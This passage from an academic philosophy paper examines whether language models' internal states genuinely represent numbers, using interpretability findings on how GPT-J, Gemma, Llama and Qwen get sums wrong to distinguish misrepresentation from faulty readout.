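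Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the inner states of such a model could be about anything but text. They start from a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which a system that speaks no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, so every definition leads only to more symbols. They separate five things that people mean by "grounding" and argue that the central one is reference, the connection between an inner state and the thing it picks out. They think the causal history of some language models is enough for this connection, particularly if the models have learned from human feedback. They consider images or a body neither necessary nor sufficient for it, and they don't claim that the models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they also allow some grounding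 in limited domains without human feedback.

Addition looks like a good candidate for a limited domain of this kind, but numbers are hard to fit into a theory about causal history. The number 37 doesn't cause anything, so it can't cause people to write about it as coconuts can. A model can still have a history with correct sums. A learner can also get more from text about addition than from text about coconuts, because a written sum is itself an example of addition, while no text contains a coconut's taste or weight.

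Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a theory like Shea's to language models, though not to arithmetic. He accepts that models which handle only text might exploit a correspondence with the real world. Whether one does depends partly on its task. To show why the task can be hard to identify, Williams imagines that Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write.

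Williams decides between such tasks by looking at training history, as Shea does. Pretraining compares the model's output only with the next token, so a false but common continuation counts as a success. He concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting probable text. A model trained on human feedback can acquire the task of answering truthfully, because raters reject answers for being wrong or unhelpful. On this view, GPT-J doesn't have the task of adding, however well it adds. GPT-2-XL may have acquired that task when Zhou and colleagues trained it further on nothing but sums.

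This contrast seems too sharp for arithmetic. Human raters approve of 52 as the answer to 37 + 15 because it is the sum, and the people who wrote the training text put 52 there for the same reason. A rater who added badly would mislead a model just as a careless writer would. The small network also learned only by comparing its outputs with listed tokens. If learning this way means that GPT-J lacks the task of adding, it is hard to see why the small network has it, except that its list contained no mistakes. Williams could reply that raters judge the model's own answers, which the writers of the training text did not do.

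A model can exploit a correspondence with numbers even if addition isn't its overall task. Williams points out that predicting text may involve representing the facts as an intermediate step. For example, to write like someone who is bad at geography, a model might first represent a country's true capital and then choose a different city. If nobody has written down a long sum before, the model has no statistics about its answer to copy, so adding is the most obvious way to predict it.

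To find out which correspondence a model exploits, Williams suggests changing the geometry of its activations in two ways, once to match the facts more closely and once to match the statistics of the text more closely. Whichever change improves performance more would show which correspondence the model uses. He cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved models' activations for cities away from the positions that matched the cities' true latitude and longitude. The models then did much worse at naming the right country. But Chen and colleagues didn't test a rival correspondence with the text. They also scored the answers by their truth, although the models had only been pretrained and, by Williams's standard, should have been scored by how probable the answers were.

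The patching experiments on GPT-J have the same feature, because they measure the logit of the correct sum. For most sums the correct answer is also the most probable continuation, so it makes little difference which one is measured. An experimenter could make the two differ by prompting the model with sums done by a pupil who always forgets to carry. After several of these, the most probable answer to 37 + 15 is 42. If GPT-J answered 42 and its middle layers still produced the helix for 52, the model would be adding correctly as a step towards predicting a wrong sum.

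## Whether a wrong sum is a misrepresentation

When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is usually off by exactly ten, as 42 would be for 37 + 15. Whether something inside the model misrepresents the sum in such a case depends on where the mistake arises.

### Room for error

Any theory of representation has to explain how a state can be wrong about something and still be about it. Suppose a state in an adding network normally occurs when the sum is 52 and occasionally when it is 53. We could say that the state represents 52 and is sometimes mistaken, or equally that it represents "52, or 53 on those occasions" and is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Shea answers it by arguing that content helps explain successes, and the occasions with 53 don't contribute to any success.

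A state can misrepresent 37 + 15 only if something beyond this one occasion determines its content, such as how the network's states correspond to numbers across the sums it gets right. Something else has to determine the target. Here the prompt and the task of adding make the target 52, so the state misrepresents the sum if its content is some other number.

The printed answer 42 is false whatever the network's inner state, because "42" is a public numeral. But a false answer can come from an accurate inner state. On Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account, an inaccurate inner map can cause a failure, but a traveller can also get lost by misreading an accurate map.

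A network that answers 42 may have the wrong vehicle, a state that stands for 42 when it should stand for 52. It may instead have the right vehicle, which later layers misread. The remaining possibility is noise, where the state is slightly out of place and the readout is slightly biased, and neither would have caused the mistake alone. Noise here means deviations that follow no rule anyone has found, rather than random variation, because the same prompt gives essentially the same activations every time.

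### GPT-J's mistakes

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J fails on 19.5% of the 10,000 sums. In more than half of these failures, it answers with a number. The other answers aren't numbers, so they give little reason to think that the model represented the wrong sum. Of the wrong numbers, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high.

The researchers used a chi-squared test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce a difference between groups, to rule out forgotten carries, so they suspected the readout. They seem right about carrying, but the helix could still be wrong for other reasons. For example, the angle on the circle of period 100 might be off by a tenth of a turn.

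Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for a faulty readout comes from GPT-J's final scores. The scores tend to repeat every ten, so 42 and 62 score highly when the answer is 52. A straight line fitted through the scores nearly always slopes down, so the model is biased towards smaller answers. They use this bias to explain why answers that are ten too low are more common than answers that are ten too high, and why GPT-J does worse with large numbers.

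This could happen in a simplified readout where each of the four circles contributes the cosine of the angle between the sum's point and the candidate's point, all four count equally, and the candidates are the numbers below 100. If the helix for 52 is perfect, 52 scores 4, 42 and 62 both score 3.81, and the neighbours 51 and 53 score only 1.12. If the scores also fall by 0.02 for each step up in the candidates, 42 gains 0.2 relative to 52. That is more than the 0.19 gap between them, so the readout gives 42 instead of 52.

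But the same lean pushes 62 further down, so it can't explain the 27.9% of wrong numbers that are ten too high. Some of those may come from irregularities in the readout, since the late neurons' effects on the scores are periodic but don't follow simple waves. Others may come from a misplaced point. Without any lean, the point on the period-100 circle would have to move more than 18 degrees, past the place for 57, before 62 overtook 52. Scores that repeat every ten don't show which cause produced an error, because a helix for 62 would produce them too.

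### Reading the helix on a failed sum

The helices for 42 and 52 agree on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. They differ only on the line and on the circle of period 100, where 42 is at 151.2 degrees and 52 is at 187.2. The table shows how each fault could make the simplified readout, which ignores the line, answer 42 to 37 + 15.

| Fault | Point on the period-100 circle | Lean per step | Number read off the helix | Answer | Answer after patching in a perfect 52 |
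|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vehicle | 151.2°, the place for 42 | None | 42 | 42 | 52 |
| Misreading | 187.2°, the place for 52 | 0.02 | 52 | 42 | 42 |
| Noise | 176.4°, the place for 49 | 0.01 | 52, with one circle out of line | 42 | 52 |

In the noise case, the displaced point alone would still give 52, and so would the lean alone. Together they give 42.

Two experiments would therefore separate the faults. In the first, the experimenter reads the number off the helix when the model fails. In the second, they replace the model's helix with a perfect one and see whether the answer changes. The reading has to come at about layer 18, once GPT-J has built the sum, because the later state increasingly reflects the answer the model is about to give and might show 42 whatever went wrong. The experimenter should also fit the helix only to sums the model gets right, so that the failures can't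 influence which point on the helix counts as 52.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran neither experiment, since they patched only on sums that GPT-J gets right. Their published analysis therefore doesn't show whether that helix is correct when the answer is wrong.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan looked for the right answer inside a model that had given a wrong one. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly 320,000 sums of three-digit numbers. It got 3,329 wrong, about 1%, and all but one of these had a wrong hundreds digit. They then trained probes on the activations at the equals sign for 800 sums, half of which the model had answered with a wrong hundreds digit. In the late layers, the best probes identified the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time, about as often as other probes identified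 the digit the model was about to give.

The model got half of these sums right, so a probe that only picked up the model's own answer would have been 50% accurate. To exceed 90%, a probe must have found the correct digit in at least four out of five of the sums the model got wrong.

The probe might have found the two input numbers in the activations and added them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 that could read the input digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. The digits of the sum only became readable in much later layers, so the probes probably weren't doing the whole sum. Sun and colleagues still don't claim that the model cleanly represents the right answer. They think it more plausible that the probes sharpen partial, noisy information that the model's own readout doesn't fully decode.

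This result lies somewhere between misreading and noise. It doesn't show that the model has the right vehicle in Shea's sense. Late states contain traces of both the right digit and the wrong one, and a trace that no later layer uses isn't yet a representation. A probe trained on failed sums may also learn a correction that the model never makes. When the researchers used a related detector on word problems and prompted the model to redo the flagged steps, the best wording corrected only 11.8% of the genuine mistakes, so the right answer evidently wasn't readily available to the model.

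Štefánik and colleagues looked at other operations in Llama 3.2 3B, which made no mistakes in their additions.

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Failures in which a probe found the right result at some layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

"At some layer" is a generous standard, because a probe gets another chance to find the right result at every layer. But the researchers also found layers where the right result tended to disappear. In more than 10% of all division cases, the result was readable just before the fifth layer but not after it. That would be a fault in the middle of the computation, in which a later part spoils a correct vehicle. Removing a suspect layer improved accuracy in four of the six cases they tried.

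They also pushed activations on failed problems towards the wave pattern for the right number. This repaired up to 30% of the failures in multiplication and up to 42% in division, depending on the layer. If the vehicle had been right and only the readout wrong, supplying a better vehicle shouldn't have helped. So the repairs suggest that the vehicle was wrong in a good share of the failures, although the researchers chose the push strength that worked best for each layer.

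### Misplaced inputs and near misses

A model's representation of a number can also be wrong before the model starts adding. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained a probe to recover each number from its embedding, using the waves that most embeddings share. The proportion of failed additions that included a number the probe got wrong ranged from 1.2% for one Llama model to 41% for one OLMo model. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because if the probe gets many numbers wrong, many sums will include one of them, whether or not the model adds correctly.

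For Llama 3 1B, the probe got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. Of these, only 4 could be an input, because the additions used inputs from 1 to 499. It appears in about 0.4% of the pairs but in 4.6% of the failures. Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the embeddings of all four numbers to fit the common pattern and changed nothing else in the model. Errors in additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

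This is the kind of evidence that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's definition requires, since success increased when the experimenters improved the match. It is only four numbers, though, and most of the errors remained. The same study compared failed and successful sums in two small models and found that both kinds of sum used the same attention heads, but that the models gave lower probabilities to the wrong answers. Kadlčík and colleagues take this to suggest that failed and successful sums differ in degree, not in kind.

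Wen and colleagues attribute wrong sums entirely to noise. They assume that Qwen3-4B rounds a continuous estimate of the carry down to a whole number, and that the estimate has random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A true value of 0.97, just short of a carry, then comes out above 1 about 27% of the time, and the model wrongly carries a one. At 0.9 the risk is 2%, and at 0.5 it is practically zero. The measured errors peak near whole numbers, as expected under these assumptions, and the fitted curve accounts for 80% of the variation.

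The rest of the computation works well. A probe correctly reads the last digit of the column's own sum 98.6% of the time. When Wen and colleagues combined the probe's digit with the true carry to correct suspicious answers, the model's accuracy on single digits rose from about 86% to 96%. When they used the true column sum and the probe's estimate of the carry instead, accuracy reached only 90.5%.

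Wen and colleagues describe these mistakes as failures to turn a correct inner quantity into the right digit, which would make them misreadings. But their formula adds noise to the estimate and then rounds the result correctly, so the error occurs before rounding. An estimate of 1.01 for a true value of 0.97, for example, is already off by 0.04. That seems to be a slight misrepresentation, which rounding turns into a wrong digit. If similarity comes in degrees, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose, the state is nearly perfect even though the answer is wrong.

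Mistakes of this type look much like GPT-J's. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorts language models' wrong sums into misaligned digits and "close carries", in which a digit is off by one next to a column that only just produces or misses a carry. For 11 + 19 = 30, an answer in the twenties counts as a close carry. An answer of 20 would be ten too low, like nearly half of GPT-J's wrong numbers, but forgotten carries don't seem to explain those, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its cause.

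### Wrong by ten, right in the last digit

The answer 42 to 37 + 15 is wrong, but its last digit is right. The last digit is also right in at least 73.6% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, compared with about 10% if last digits were random. In Gemma, 84% of the wrong sums had the right last digit. One might say that in these cases the models are wrong about the sum but right about its residue modulo 10.

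GPT-J might answer 42 when the correct sum is 52. If it built the helix for 42, the circle of period 10 correctly represents that the sum ends in 2, but the circle of period 100 falsely represents that the sum leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 100, so the helix as a whole misrepresents the sum. If it built the helix for 52 and the later layers decoded it incorrectly, the answer is wrong even though the circles represented the sum correctly.

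People who think that networks exploit the correspondence can accept either verdict, but they can't count a wrong sum with the right last digit as half a success. Addition requires the whole sum, and training gave a wrong token no extra credit for ending in the right digit. The experiment on failed sums also matters to them. If the helix is right in nearly all of those sums, its likeness to the numbers would still help explain GPT-J's successes, but the failures would no longer show what happens when the likeness breaks down.

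The view that networks use detectors and lookup most easily explains answers that are off by ten. On this view, the detectors for the last digit worked and those for the rough size misfired, so only one of two separate states was false. But Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers in Llama3-8B suggests that sometimes no detector misfires and the right answer gets too little total support. In those cases, a defender of the view would have to say that the error involves no misrepresentation.

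The mathematician's definition doesn't allow for inaccurate representations. If the states for 37 and 15 combine into the state for 42, we can say only that the defining equation holds modulo 10 and fails modulo 100. Egan's version allows for mistakes, provided that GPT-J is supposed to compute addition. But one could also describe GPT-J as correctly computing a slightly different function, whose value for 37 and 15 is 42. This is the disjunction problem again, now about the whole model. A deflationist can choose addition because it is simpler and because researchers want to know about addition. A realist will want the choice to rest on something about GPT-J, most obviously its training, since the sums in its training text mostly had the right answers.
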